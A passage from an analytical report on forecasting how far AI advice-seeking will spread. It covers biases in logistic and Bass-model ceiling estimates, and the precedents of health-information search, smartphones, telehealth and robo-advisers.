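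The later part of the curve may also depend on people who haven't yet affected the data. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection in two populations, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. Two versions of the simulation with very different immunity and incubation periods produced the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Chatbot enthusiasts could be like the 10%, and how fast they started asking AI about their moods may not help predict how fast older people will.

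The size of the bias in the estimated ceiling depends on how much of the curve is visible. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated 10,000 noisy logistic curves with 50 data points each and fitted them at different stages. When adoption had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the fitting method best suited to the simulated noise gave a median estimate of 0.4 times the true ceiling. Nonlinear least squares, a more common method, gave a median of 0.7 times, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The downward bias lasted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout.

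Marketing researchers had found the same problem in the Bass model decades earlier. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted by the last observation. They re-estimated the model for twelve real innovations as they added later data. Each 10% increase in observed adoption came with a rise of about 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10% in q. If that pattern held while adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by around 40%.

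They then simulated data from a true Bass process, so the model was correct, but the estimates still drifted. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. This happened because the data contained too little information for the number of unknowns. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible increased the drift in estimates for six innovations.

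Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to find out how much of the curve the data must cover to estimate its ceiling. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve, and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. (Theodore Modis later gave the confidence level as 95%.) The youth surveys don't meet the accuracy condition, because the margin of error on the second reading is about 13% of its value. We can't tell whether they cover half the curve, because that depends on the ceiling, which is the number the rule is meant to check. They cover at least half if the ceiling is 30%, but less than a fifth if it is 100%.

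Correcting for the bias by judgement doesn't reliably remove it either. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Modis used this correction to forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later the forecast was 18% too low. Modis rightly points out that this is within the expected error, but the correction still gave little protection against underestimating.

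Forecasts of epidemics and oil production have been wrong in the same direction, and by much more. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. A little more than a year later, the count was at least ten times that.

Not every study finds a low bias. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on how lopsided the true curve is. Langrené and colleagues also report a 2004 study in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, gave unbiased estimates from data that stopped before the peak in sales. A better search method helps when a program gets stuck on a poor answer, but not when several very different answers fit the data equally well, as with the youth surveys.

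Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted to early data as a lower bound, because early estimates tend to settle at about twice the current level and the true ceiling is often much higher. For the youth surveys, twice the current level would be 38%. If a product's growth starts to slow very early, however, the estimate is better read as an upper bound. AI mental health advice could be such a case if the young people with the greatest need have already tried it, and the flat number of monthly users is some evidence for this.

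### Separate curves for reach and intensity

The discussion so far covers only reach, but episode share also depends on intensity, which can move quite differently. In the youth surveys, the share of respondents who asked AI at least monthly fell slightly while reach rose by almost half. A logistic curve fitted to monthly use would have a growth rate just below zero, whatever its ceiling. Among ChatGPT users, by contrast, intensity has risen, and most of the growth in non-work messages has come from people who had already joined.

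A single curve for total AI episodes would hide the separate patterns in reach and intensity. If reach doubles from 30% to 60% of adults while intensity triples from 3 to 9 episodes per user a month, monthly AI episodes per 100 adults would rise from 90 to 540. Fitting a curve to reach alone and holding intensity at 3 would give a forecast of 180.

Reach can't pass 100%, but the limit on intensity is the number of questions people have about their own lives, which induced demand can raise. Intensity can also fall, because late adopters may have less use for the product than early ones did.

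Diffusion researchers met this problem with products that people buy repeatedly. Langrené and colleagues describe a 1987 model by Norton and Bass that multiplies the number of adopters by an average rate of repeat buying, the same split as reach times intensity. A later version separates first purchases from repeat ones, because it was hard to tell from the total alone how many people owned the product.

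The standard Bass model assumes that adopters never leave. This suits survey data on whether people have *ever* asked AI for advice, but not data on current use, because some people stop. An extended version subtracts a fixed fraction of current users each year. With average values of p and q and a tenth of users leaving annually, current use levels off at 76% of m, even though those who leave can come back. A forecaster who fits a curve to "ever" figures and treats the result as active users will overestimate AI episodes.

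### When the product keeps changing

A logistic curve has a fixed growth rate and a fixed ceiling. That assumption is reasonable for refrigerators but less so for chatbots, which have become more capable and cheaper to run since 2022. Asking a chatbot for advice also now includes talking to it aloud.

Bass and two colleagues dealt with price in 1994 by multiplying the adoption rate by a factor that depends on how quickly prices and other conditions are changing:

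dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) × x(t)

If prices fall by the same percentage every year, x is constant and makes the estimates of p and q larger. A curve fitted to past data then already includes the effect of falling prices, so they won't throw off the forecast as long as they keep falling at the same rate. Modis similarly argues that if rivals launched powerful products throughout the period covered by the data, another launch is no reason to doubt the curve.

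However, x changes only how fast adoption approaches the ceiling, not the ceiling itself. For advice, the ceiling probably changes more than the speed does. A chatbot that remembers last month's quarrel, or that a doctor's surgery recommends, could attract people who would never have used the 2025 version at any price. A ceiling of 30% might be correct for the chatbots that McBain and colleagues asked about and still be a poor forecast for 2030.

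*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, allows for new waves of technology by adding together three logistic curves, for older machine learning, generative AI and autonomous systems. Their ceilings are 4, 3.5 and 2.5 on a ten-point scale. The idea is sound, because a single curve with a fixed ceiling will be too low whenever a new wave arrives. But three curves need nine parameters instead of three, and nobody has data on a wave that has barely begun. Van den Bulte and Lilien's result on flexible models suggests that trying to estimate all nine would make the estimates worse. A forecaster can do nearly as well by directly estimating how likely better products are to raise the ceiling, and by how much.

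### Taking the ceiling from comparable technologies

If early data can't determine the ceiling, forecasters might be able to estimate it from an older technology whose adoption has already levelled off. This is the most useful remedy because the ceiling is the biggest source of error. Once it is fixed, errors in the growth rate mostly affect when adoption reaches it.

Borrowing a ceiling from an earlier technology also makes the forecast depend on which technology is chosen. Search engines, smartphones and telehealth levelled off at very different levels of use, and in the worked fit, the 2030 forecasts with ceilings of 30% and 100% differ by 56 percentage points. The comparison also has to match the measure being forecast. A technology that nearly everyone has tried can suggest a ceiling for the share of people who will try AI, but not for the share of their questions they will take to it.

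Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from the epidemic literature that forecasts become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its ceiling. The youth figure of 19.2% meets that condition only if the ceiling is below 58%. The ceiling estimates in the paper that proposed the rule were far too low, so the rule is worth using only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence.

Forecasters can also borrow growth rates, and Sandberg and colleagues tested whether this improves estimates of the ceiling. In each of 500 runs, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy points on the first half of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The improvement looks real, but the test was easy for both versions because the method started by treating all ceilings from 0 to 2 as equally likely, a range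 centred on the true value.

It is hard to know which growth rate to borrow for AI. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted logistic curves to two series on AI at work. Surveys of companies gave a k of 0.25, and the share of US job adverts related to AI gave 0.13. For its projections of AI agents, the paper used 0.85. At these rates, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take 18, 34 and 5 years respectively. All three rates are slower than the rate in the youth fit with a 30% ceiling, and only 0.85 is faster than the rate with a 100% ceiling.

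### Pooling countries or age groups

Pooling means fitting many groups together so that data from each group inform the estimates for the others. Langrené and colleagues describe models in which each country has its own ceiling, while p and q depend on national characteristics. They also review Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible values based on similar products and narrow it as data arrive. Both approaches reduce the error that one small or unusual sample can cause.

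Pooling data across groups can't reveal a ceiling that none of them has approached. It worked well for products that reached some countries years before others, because adoption in the earlier countries indicated where the later ones were heading. But ChatGPT became available in much of the world at nearly the same time, so data from twenty countries in their fourth year of chatbot use all cover the same early part of the curve.

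Age groups look more promising, since young adults use AI for emotional support far more than older people do. But fitting each group separately can give implausible results, as the youth surveys show. Reach rose from 22.2% to 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21, and from about 8% to about 16% among younger respondents. With a ceiling of 50% for both groups, the fitted growth rates are 0.22 and 1.29, which would put the younger group ahead of the older one by the middle of 2026. That is hard to believe, and the difference in rates is most likely noise, given how few 18- to 21-year-olds answered the first survey. Pooling would improve the estimates by pulling the two rates towards each other.

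People move from one age group to the next as they get older. Most of the people who will be 18 to 21 in late 2030 were 13 to 16 at the time of the second survey, and anyone who has ever asked AI for advice will always count as having done so. For forecasts over five or ten years, it makes more sense to follow people by year of birth than by age group. This also avoids assuming that today's 70-year-olds will eventually behave like today's 20-year-olds. Much of the change may instead come from the 20-year-olds getting older.

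### Averaging several models

S-curves vary in shape, and forecasters rarely know in advance which one suits a new product. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 warning by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Averaging several models is sensible when the choice between them is close to arbitrary.

The youth surveys can show how much it would help. The table adds a third curve, the Bertalanffy–Richards, which levels off toward its ceiling more slowly than it takes off at the start. It uses the asymmetry value that Wagenvoort found best for past technologies.

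| Assumed ceiling | Logistic | Bass | Bertalanffy–Richards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 100% | 86% | 74% | 81% |

The choice of curve (across the rows) makes a difference of at most 12 points, while the choice of ceiling (down the columns) makes a difference of 44 to 56 points. Averaging the three curves therefore removes the error from the choice of curve but not the larger error from the ceiling. If the ceiling for each curve were estimated from early data, all three estimates would probably be too low, and so would their average.

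Averaging across ceilings is more worthwhile, provided the forecaster discloses the weights. Weighting the three logistic results equally gives 55% for 2030. Giving the lowest ceiling half the weight and the others a quarter each gives 49%. The range of the three results, from 30% to 86%, is more informative than either average.

### Wide ranges, checked on past data

A forecaster can also give a range for the ceiling and use past technologies to find out how wide such ranges have needed to be. The test is to forecast a technology's adoption from only its early data, then compare the forecast with what happened. Repeated across many technologies, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside the 90% ranges if the method is sound.

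Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, tested this on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They used a Bertalanffy–Richards curve with Bayesian estimates that drew on the other technologies, so their test also covers pooling. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual outcome, even when made decades ahead with adoption at 5% of its ceiling. That is far better than one would expect from the raw fits in Wagenvoort's simulations, and it is the best evidence that S-curves can be useful this early.

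There are two reasons to expect worse results for AI advice. First, all 120 technologies were mature and had to show a complete S-curve to be selected, so the results exclude failures such as products that stalled at 15% of their early promise. Second, most of the series were long, whereas AI advice has two comparable readings. Wagenvoort's thesis includes a separate method for correcting low ceilings, which worked well in simulations with 50 data points but was doubtful for electric cars, with 15. The correction depends on an estimate of the noise, which can't be made from two points.

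Accuracy to within a factor of two is also less impressive for a percentage than for a quantity such as solar power, which has plenty of room to grow. If the central forecast for reach is 40%, the range is 20% to 80%. Wagenvoort and colleagues report a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours for the world's solar energy in 2050, and the version in Wagenvoort's thesis runs from 13 to 470. Anyone who uses a fitted curve to forecast AI's reach in 2036 and claims accuracy to within five percentage points is claiming more precision than the method has achieved even with much better data.

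## How search, smartphones, telehealth and automated financial advice spread

Forecasters can't tell from early survey data where AI advice will level off, so they have to look at older technologies whose growth has already slowed. Four are similar enough to AI advice to be useful, but their use settled at very different levels. Around 70% of Americans who look for health information start on the internet, and 91% of adults own a smartphone. Telehealth, meaning care by video or phone, makes up over 40% of mental health claims in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, but about 6% of primary care visits nationally. Automated investment services held under 1% of Americans' investable money in early 2020, although consultants had forecast almost 6%.

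### Online search for health information

Search is the closest precedent because researchers have measured its share as well as its reach. HINTS, the US government's survey on health information, includes a question about where people went first the last time they looked for health information. Respondents have to remember only one occasion, so their answers come closer to a share of problems than answers about general habits do.

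| Year | Internet first | Doctor or other provider first |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 49% | 11% |
| 2008 | 61% | – |
| 2011 | 70% | 14% |
| 2013 | 69% | 15% |
| 2017 | 74% | – |
| Late 2020 (another survey) | 66% | 19% |

The 2003 figures come from *Trust and sources of health information* (2005), and the 2008 and 2017 figures come from *The Role of Family as a Source of Health Information*. For 2011, the internet's share comes from Heumann and Steinhubl (2025), *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms*, and the doctors' share comes from Swoboda, Van Hulle and colleagues (2018), *Odds of talking to healthcare providers as the initial source*. Both 2013 figures come from Kim, Yuan and colleagues (2018), *Understanding the Digital Gap Among US Adults With Disability*. The last row comes from Research!America's poll *The most recent time you looked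 for information about health*, which asked the same question.

Web browsers appeared in the mid-1990s, so the internet took at most about eight years to go from 10% to roughly half of first sources. Its share then grew more slowly, by 12 points in the next five years and 13 in the nine after that. It has stayed near 70% since 2011, about 15 years after the first browsers.

These percentages leave out people who have never looked for health information, because the National Cancer Institute, which runs HINTS, asks the question only of those who have. Of the 14,451 people who took part between 2011 and 2014, 17% had never looked, so the internet was the usual starting point for roughly 57% of all adults. The 2003 figures are less comparable than the rest because that year's survey focused on cancer.

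The answer options in a survey can affect its results more than several years of real change in behaviour. In 2022 Research!America asked a similar question but split the internet into general websites, expert websites and social media. Doctors came first for 41% of respondents and the three online options together for 40%, according to *The most recent time you looked for health information*. Behaviour can't have changed that much in two years. YouGov found in 2026 that 8% of adults turned to AI first for health information, but it listed AI and search engines separately, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 70% in HINTS.

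The internet gained its share from sources other than doctors. Providers were the first source for 11% of people in 2003 and 15% in 2013. All other sources apart from the internet, including books, magazines, leaflets, relatives and friends, fell from about 40% to 16%. By 2011–14, publications accounted for 9% and family, friends and colleagues for 5%. Some of the apparent fall may come from the change of subject from cancer to health in general, but that seems unlikely to explain all 24 points.

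AI starts from a different position because its main competitor as a first source is now the internet. If AI took over the internet's entire 70% share of first sources, doctors' share might not change. AI's share of all advice-seeking episodes would be lower, at 35% if people always followed their first source with one conversation with a person.

#### Trust and doctor visits

People looked for health information online, often without trusting it much. In 2013, 69% of health information seekers had gone to the internet first, but only 14% trusted it a lot, while 70% had a high level of trust in health providers. Trust in online information had fallen between 2002 and 2008, according to *Where do you go for your cancer-related info?*, an article in CURE, a magazine for cancer patients. *How clinician-patient communication affects trust in health information sources* (Asan, Yu and Crotty, 2021)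 found that doctors were still more trusted in 2018, when about 95% of Americans trusted them at least somewhat, compared with 69% for the internet.

The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the people who run medicine fell by about 13 points between 1990 and 2022, to 33%. Heumann and Steinhubl (2026), in *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking*, think it unlikely that internet use directly caused this. They point to the cost of care and the difficulty of getting it, which could lower confidence and also send people online.

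Chatbots' present ratings are weak evidence that their share of advice-seeking will stay low. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* that in October 2025, 65% of Americans who got health information from providers called it highly accurate, and 48% of those who used major health websites said the same of the information there. Most people who got health information from chatbots called it only somewhat accurate. Many people had about as much confidence in the internet when they were already going there first. People can also check an answer elsewhere, and 73% of Americans get health information from at least three kinds of source.

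Evidence on whether search reduced doctor visits is mixed. Heumann and Steinhubl compared Google searches for three symptoms with visits to US doctors' offices and hospitals from 2004 to 2019, adjusting for population:

| Symptom | Change in searches | Change in visits |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | +208% | −41.5% |
| Sore throat | +290% | −40% |
| Stomach pain | +490% | −6% (not significant) |

The symptom with the largest rise in searches had the smallest fall in visits, which we would not expect if searching were the main cause of the fall. Heumann and Steinhubl also tested whether changes in searches helped predict later changes in visits. With their more cautious treatment of missing data, this was true only for cough. They had at most 16 yearly figures for each symptom. Cost may have kept people away from doctors in the same period. In a 2019 Gallup poll, a third of respondents said they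 or a relative had put off treatment in the past year because of cost.

Even so, the figures give a rough upper limit on how many visits each search replaced. Searches for "cough" rose by about 33 million a year while visits fell by about 15 million. If search had caused the whole fall, each extra search would have replaced 0.45 of a visit. The same calculation gives 0.43 for sore throat and 0.1 for stomach pain. The true rates must be lower, because the count leaves out the many other phrases people type when they have a cough.

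#### When the need is serious

The internet's lead over health providers shrinks when people imagine needing an answer badly. In 2013, HINTS researchers also asked where people would go first if they had a strong need for health information, and 47% chose the internet and 45% a provider. For the most recent real search, the shares were 69% and 15%. *Digital information-seeking behaviors among cancer survivors* reports that when survivors were asked in 2021 about a strong need for information on cancer, 58% chose a provider and 23% the internet. Many of them presumably already had a specialist to call.

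However, people don't always do what they say they would. In 2003 half of adults said they would prefer to ask their doctor first, but only 11% of those who had looked for information had done so. This may be because websites were available at any hour, even if a doctor was the better source. The 47% is therefore probably too low an estimate of what people with a serious problem do. AI is at least as easy to reach at any hour as a website.

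The history of search suggests that people with health questions will turn first to online tools of any kind, including AI, at most about 70% of the time, and perhaps half the time when the question is serious. AI's share of that depends on how far it replaces conventional search. The limit may also rise as younger generations age. In 2011–14, 39% of people over 75 had started with a doctor, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45, and many in the younger group will still be looking for health information in 2041.

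### Smartphones

Smartphones show how far a technology's reach can spread, and how little that reveals about any single use. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) gives the full series for US adults:

| Survey date | Own a smartphone |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% |
| January 2013 | 51% |
| July 2015 | 68% |
| November 2016 | 77% |
| February 2019 | 81% |
| February 2021 | 85% |
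| September 2023 | 90% |
| June 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 91% |

Pew's first reading of smartphone ownership was already 35%, so the series doesn't show when ownership passed 10%. Extending a logistic curve backwards from the readings, with a ceiling of 91%, gives an estimate of five to seven years for the rise from 10% to 50% of adults. Ownership then took almost 11 more years to reach its plateau. Part of the last increase may reflect a change of method, because Pew switched from phone interviews to web and postal questionnaires between the 2021 and 2023 surveys.

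Smartphone ownership has leveled off at a high but not quite universal level. In 2026, 97% of adults under 50 own a smartphone, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over and 80% of people in households earning less than $30,000. Those gaps remain after 15 years in which phones became much more useful, and they also limit who can use a chatbot that runs on a phone.

More adults own smartphones than look up health information online. In the second half of 2022, between 85% and 90% of adults owned a smartphone. HealthDay's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Use Internet to Look for Health* (2023) reports that 58.5% of adults in that period had looked for health information online in the past 12 months, and 41.5% had used the internet to communicate with a doctor or a doctor's office. HINTS gave a higher figure for looking up health information that year, 85% of internet users, so the gap may be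 smaller.

Chatbots already show a similar ratio for health. Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 34% used them for health in June, a ratio of about 0.7. For emotional support the ratio was only 0.2. If chatbot use rose to the smartphone's 91% and both ratios stayed the same, 63% of adults would use chatbots for health and 19% for emotional support. Growth in health use would then depend mostly on how many more people take up chatbots, while growth in emotional support would depend more on what existing users are willing to discuss with them.

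Smartphones also replaced home broadband less than their reach would suggest. Nine in ten adults have one, but most added it to the connection they already had. The share of adults who own a smartphone but have no broadband at home rose from 8% in 2013 to 20% in 2018 and is now 16%. Even these figures overstate replacement, since some of those people never had broadband.

### Telehealth

Telehealth spread much faster than search or smartphones because people suddenly had no alternative. Its share of outpatient mental health claims in Medicare rose from 2.1% before the pandemic to 54.4% during it, then fell to 42.9%, according to *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending*, which covers 9.5 million patients between 2019 and 2023. In the US veterans' health system, phone and video together made up 3% of mental health visits in 2019. *Telehealth Access and Substitution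 in the VHA* reports that phone calls alone reached about 57% by the second quarter of 2020, so the climb from 10% to 50% took months at most.

Remote care remained common after patients could return to clinics. By the second quarter of 2022, only 36% of veterans' scheduled mental health visits were in person. Video, which had needed new equipment and training, had largely replaced the phone. Australia's peak was similar, with about half of subsidised mental health services delivered remotely in April 2020. But the remote share there averaged 29.5% from mid-March 2020 to late April 2021, according to *Mental Health Services Data Dashboards for Reporting to Australian Governments during COVID-19*.

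Telehealth spread much further in mental health care than in the rest of medicine. In 2021 it accounted for 50.4% of visits to mental health providers other than physicians and 42.2% of visits to psychiatrists, but 3.5% of visits to other physicians, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In primary care, its share fell from over 8% in July 2022 to just under 6% in October 2025, according to an analysis of 411 million visits reported in Health Capital's *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists*.

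Mental health's share of telehealth is less settled than the Medicare figures suggest. Among Americans with commercial insurance, remote mental health visits fell from nearly 50 million in 2023 to just under 40 million in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association's *Behavioral Health Outpaces Primary Care in 2024* (2025). They still made up 67% of all telehealth visits. Fierce Healthcare's *US telehealth utilization climbs 10.1% in Q1, led by mental health visits* reports that total telehealth use rose 10.1% in the first quarter of 2026.

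Overall telehealth use was a poor guide to its use in particular fields. About 12% of Americans had at least one telehealth visit in each year from 2021 to 2023, and telehealth made up about 4.5% of all visits, according to *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*. A forecaster who applied the 4.5% to therapy would have underestimated telehealth's share by a factor of about ten. Applying one ceiling to AI advice in every area of life would be the same mistake.

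#### Payment rules and need

In 2020 the US government let Medicare patients receive telehealth at home wherever they lived. Without that change, providers would have had little reason to offer so much of it. Between 2021 and 2023, telehealth accounted for more than 45% of visits for mental health conditions and 3.3% of other visits, according to HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health* (2026). Payment can't explain this difference, because the emergency rules covered both kinds of care.

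The better explanation is what each kind of care requires. Cantor, McBain and colleagues (2023) note in *Telehealth and In-Person Mental Health Service Utilization and Spending, 2019 to 2022* that physical conditions may need an examination or a laboratory test, while much mental health care can take place remotely. A therapist mostly listens and talks, whereas someone with a lump in the neck needs a physical examination and a scan.

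Payment may matter more to the spread of telehealth from now on. The agency that runs Medicare doesn't support permanent telehealth coverage for conditions other than mental health. The temporary rules lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored them in November only until 30 January 2026, according to the American Medical Association's report *New data details how telehealth use varies by physician specialty*. A clinic that doesn't know whether Medicare will pay next month has reason not to invest in video appointments. Most people who ask a general chatbot for advice pay nothing per question and don't involve an insurer, so this obstacle hardly affects them.

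In Medicare, telehealth mostly replaced in-person mental health care rather than adding to it. Total mental health claims barely changed, from 9,033 a month per 100,000 patients before the pandemic to 9,395 after it. Multiplying each total by telehealth's share gives a rise of about 3,840 in remote claims and a fall of about 3,480 in in-person claims, so each extra remote claim replaced 0.9 of an in-person one. AI's displacement rate may not be as high, because the same therapists provided both kinds of appointment and had limited hours, whereas a chatbot has no such limit.

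Telehealth is an encouraging precedent for AI in emotional support, because it shows that many people will discuss their feelings through a screen and will continue when they no longer have to. But telehealth patients were still talking to a trained human, whom AI would replace. About 40% is therefore better as a generous ceiling for AI's share of formal mental health support than as a central estimate.

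### Automated financial advice

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, choose and manage portfolios based on customers' stated goals and risk tolerance, with little or no human help. In June 2015 the consulting firm A.T. Kearney forecast that they would manage $2.2 trillion in the US by 2020. That would have been 5.6% of investable assets, up from 0.5%, according to Euromoney's *Fintech*.

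The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020) put the actual total in early 2020 at little more than a tenth of the forecast. If Kearney was right about the size of the whole market, that was about 0.6% of investable assets, barely above the share it estimated for 2015. Automated advice services never reached 10% of managed money in that period, so there is no rise from 10% to 50% to time.

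Kearney's forecast of robo-advice assets was far too high from the start. KPMG (2016) reproduced its year-by-year figures, which begin at $0.3 trillion in 2016 and grow by 68% a year. But Cerulli Associates, a research firm, counted only $18.7 billion in November 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015). Assets would have had to grow sixteenfold in about a year to reach Kearney's first figure. The firms may have defined the services differently. Estimates of current AI advice-seeking also vary by large factors, so a forecast of its growth could start from the wrong level too.

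Kearney surveyed 4,000 consumers with money to invest and found that only 20% had heard of automated financial advice services. When asked how likely they were to use one, 4% said extremely likely, 10% very likely, 19% likely and 36% somewhat likely, according to InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015). These answers add up to 69%, which supports the headline, but more than half of that group were only "somewhat" likely, and their answers didn't commit them to using a service. About 3% of people with bank accounts had adopted one, according to ThinkAdvisor (2015).

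Other forecasts were more accurate than the one that attracted so much attention. Cerulli expected $489 billion by 2020, about twice the eventual US total. FinanceFeeds' *Will robo-advisory firms survive sharing the market with big banks?* reported that MyPrivateBanking, another research firm, expected $255 billion worldwide. The forecasts were made within months of each other, but the highest was almost nine times the lowest.

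The shortfall came despite lower fees. Euromoney quoted an annual fee of about 0.25% of assets for automated services, compared with 1% for a human adviser. Matthias Memminger, a partner at the consulting firm Bain, blamed a lack of trust, telling The Globe and Mail that relying on an algorithm is "a leap of faith very few people are willing to make". The newspaper also pointed out that the young customers these services wanted didn't have much money yet. Both explanations are plausible, but their implications for AI differ. A lack of trust would limit AI advice on serious financial decisions for a long time. Customers' savings would grow as they got older, so having little money now is weak evidence about whom they will ask for advice.

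Established firms' automated advice services had grown quickly largely because the firms moved existing assets into them, according to Financial Planning's *Your Industry Is Being Disrupted. Here's What You Need to Know*. Such transfers raise the measured share of automated advice even when customers haven't looked for new advice. AI's measured share could rise in a similar way if banks and insurers put a chatbot in front of their human staff.

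This precedent is too pessimistic for ordinary questions about money, for two reasons. Measuring by assets gives a customer with $1 million a hundred times the weight of one with $10,000, so the services' share of customers could have been much larger than their share of money. The services also make and carry out investment decisions, which is closer to delegation than to advice. By 2026, 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it, far above the level that automated investing had reached in 2020.

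### Comparing the four

| | Search for health information | Smartphones | Telehealth | Automated investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 50% | Up to about 8 years | About 5–7 years | Months, in mental health only | Had not reached 10% by 2020 |
| Level reached | About 70% of first sources | 91% of adults | 43% of Medicare mental health claims, 6% of primary care visits | About 0.6% of investable assets in 2020 |
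| Price | Free | A device and a monthly plan | Much like an ordinary visit | About a quarter of a human adviser's fee |
| Stigma | Low, because it is private | None | Lower than in a waiting room | None |
| Regulation | Light | Light | Heavy | Heavy |
| Stakes | Usually low | Low | Moderate to high | High |
| New hardware | A computer, later a phone | The product itself | Often none | None |

The entries for stigma, regulation and stakes are judgements. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions, so the comparison can suggest which conditions matter but not how much each one matters.

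Needing new hardware seems to affect how fast a technology spreads more than how many people eventually use it. Smartphone ownership took over a decade to rise from a third of adults to nine in ten, partly because everyone had to buy a phone. Telehealth could spread in weeks because most patients already had one. AI advice can also reach most people through phones they already own.

A low price helps a technology spread but doesn't guarantee it a large share. Search was free and became the usual place to start looking for information. Automated investing cost far less than human advisers but attracted little money, while telehealth took over much of mental health care without being especially cheap. Since chatbots are free for most users, price probably won't limit their share of everyday questions.

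The stakes seem to matter most in limiting how large a share of advice-seeking a technology can reach. The strongest evidence is from health, where the share of people turning to the internet first fell from 69% to 47% when they imagined a strong need, even though its price, privacy and regulation were the same in both questions. Automated investing fits this pattern. Patients did use telehealth for serious problems, but this is consistent with the pattern because they were still consulting a professional.

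Stigma can increase AI's share, because people may prefer to ask a machine about something they wouldn't admit to a friend. None of the four technologies is a good test of this. Telehealth comes closest, since patients can see a therapist without sitting in a waiting room, but they still have to tell a person what is wrong.

Search is the obvious model for minor health questions, where online tools together account for about 70% of first sources. It probably also suits factual questions about money and work, such as how a pension is taxed or what notice an employer must give. For serious medical questions, the answers about a strong need suggest a share closer to half. Telehealth is the best guide to emotional support that people would otherwise seek from a professional. Automated investing is a reason to lower the forecast for large financial decisions, particularly when the customer hands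 over control. Smartphones are a guide only to how many people AI could reach, and a forecaster still has to estimate separately how many of them will ask for advice.

### Whether AI has a precedent at all

A sceptic could reply that none of these technologies did what a chatbot does. A search engine returned pages written for anyone with the same symptom. Telehealth connected patients to the same kind of professional as before, and an automated investment service worked from a questionnaire. A chatbot answers a particular person's question and then takes follow-up questions. Heumann and Steinhubl argue that AI at least equals the internet on cost and access and is much better at making people feel heard. In a survey they cite, 25% of patients who distrusted their doctor complained of too little time and 14% of not being listened to. Because a chatbot has unlimited time, they think it reasonable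 to expect exponential growth in the number of people who turn to online health tools first.

The objection is correct that AI has reached people quickly. ChatGPT got to 100 million users in two months, while the internet took about five years. If the ceiling on AI's share of advice-seeking depended on how quickly people try it, the precedents would be of little use.

AI's share of advice has not broken with precedent as clearly. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, 8% of US adults turned to AI first for health information. Search was the first source in about half of cases some eight years after the first browsers. To match that pace, AI would have to become the first source for about half of health questions by late 2030. A much higher share would support the objection, while a share of 20% or 30% would suggest that fast adoption was a poor guide to whom people ask. The comparison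 is loose because the surveys used different questions and no comparable figure exists for search in its fourth year.

AI also has a stronger competitor than search had. People who went online in 2003 were replacing leaflets, magazines and trips to the library, while people who ask a chatbot in 2026 are replacing a free search engine that already works well. But search engines are turning into chatbots, which could raise AI's share even if nobody decides to switch.

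Observers also announced a break with the past when automated investing appeared. A Euromoney article quoted a banker who said younger Americans "would rather trust a robot than a financial adviser", but the forecast in the same article turned out about ten times too high. This shows that a service can have enthusiastic early users and still account for a very small share of the activity. One failure doesn't show that today's claims about AI are wrong, and current chatbots are far more capable than those services were.

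Search, telehealth and automated investing are least useful as precedents for advice about relationships, family and work. Friends and family were the first source for only 5% of people looking for health information, so the search data are almost no help in judging whether a machine can replace them. Telehealth and automated investing competed mainly with professionals. Yet friends, family and colleagues probably provide more than half of all advice, and there is no measured record of an earlier technology replacing them in that role. A forecaster can use these precedents to set upper limits for health and financial advice, but needs a much wider range for the questions people now take to each other.

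## What could raise or lower the eventual level

AI's share of advice could settle well below the upper limits that earlier technologies suggest. Some factors that could raise or lower it affect only a small part of all advice-seeking. Therapists and counsellors, for example, provide less than 1% of advice episodes on both the low and the high estimate, so a law about AI therapy can't change the overall share much by itself.

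### Shortages and the cost of professionals

People can ask a free chatbot when a professional is expensive or has no appointments for six weeks. In the June 2026 survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for health. About 82% of these users (28% of adults) do so partly to get information quickly, and about 65% (22% of adults) partly because chatbots are cheap or free.

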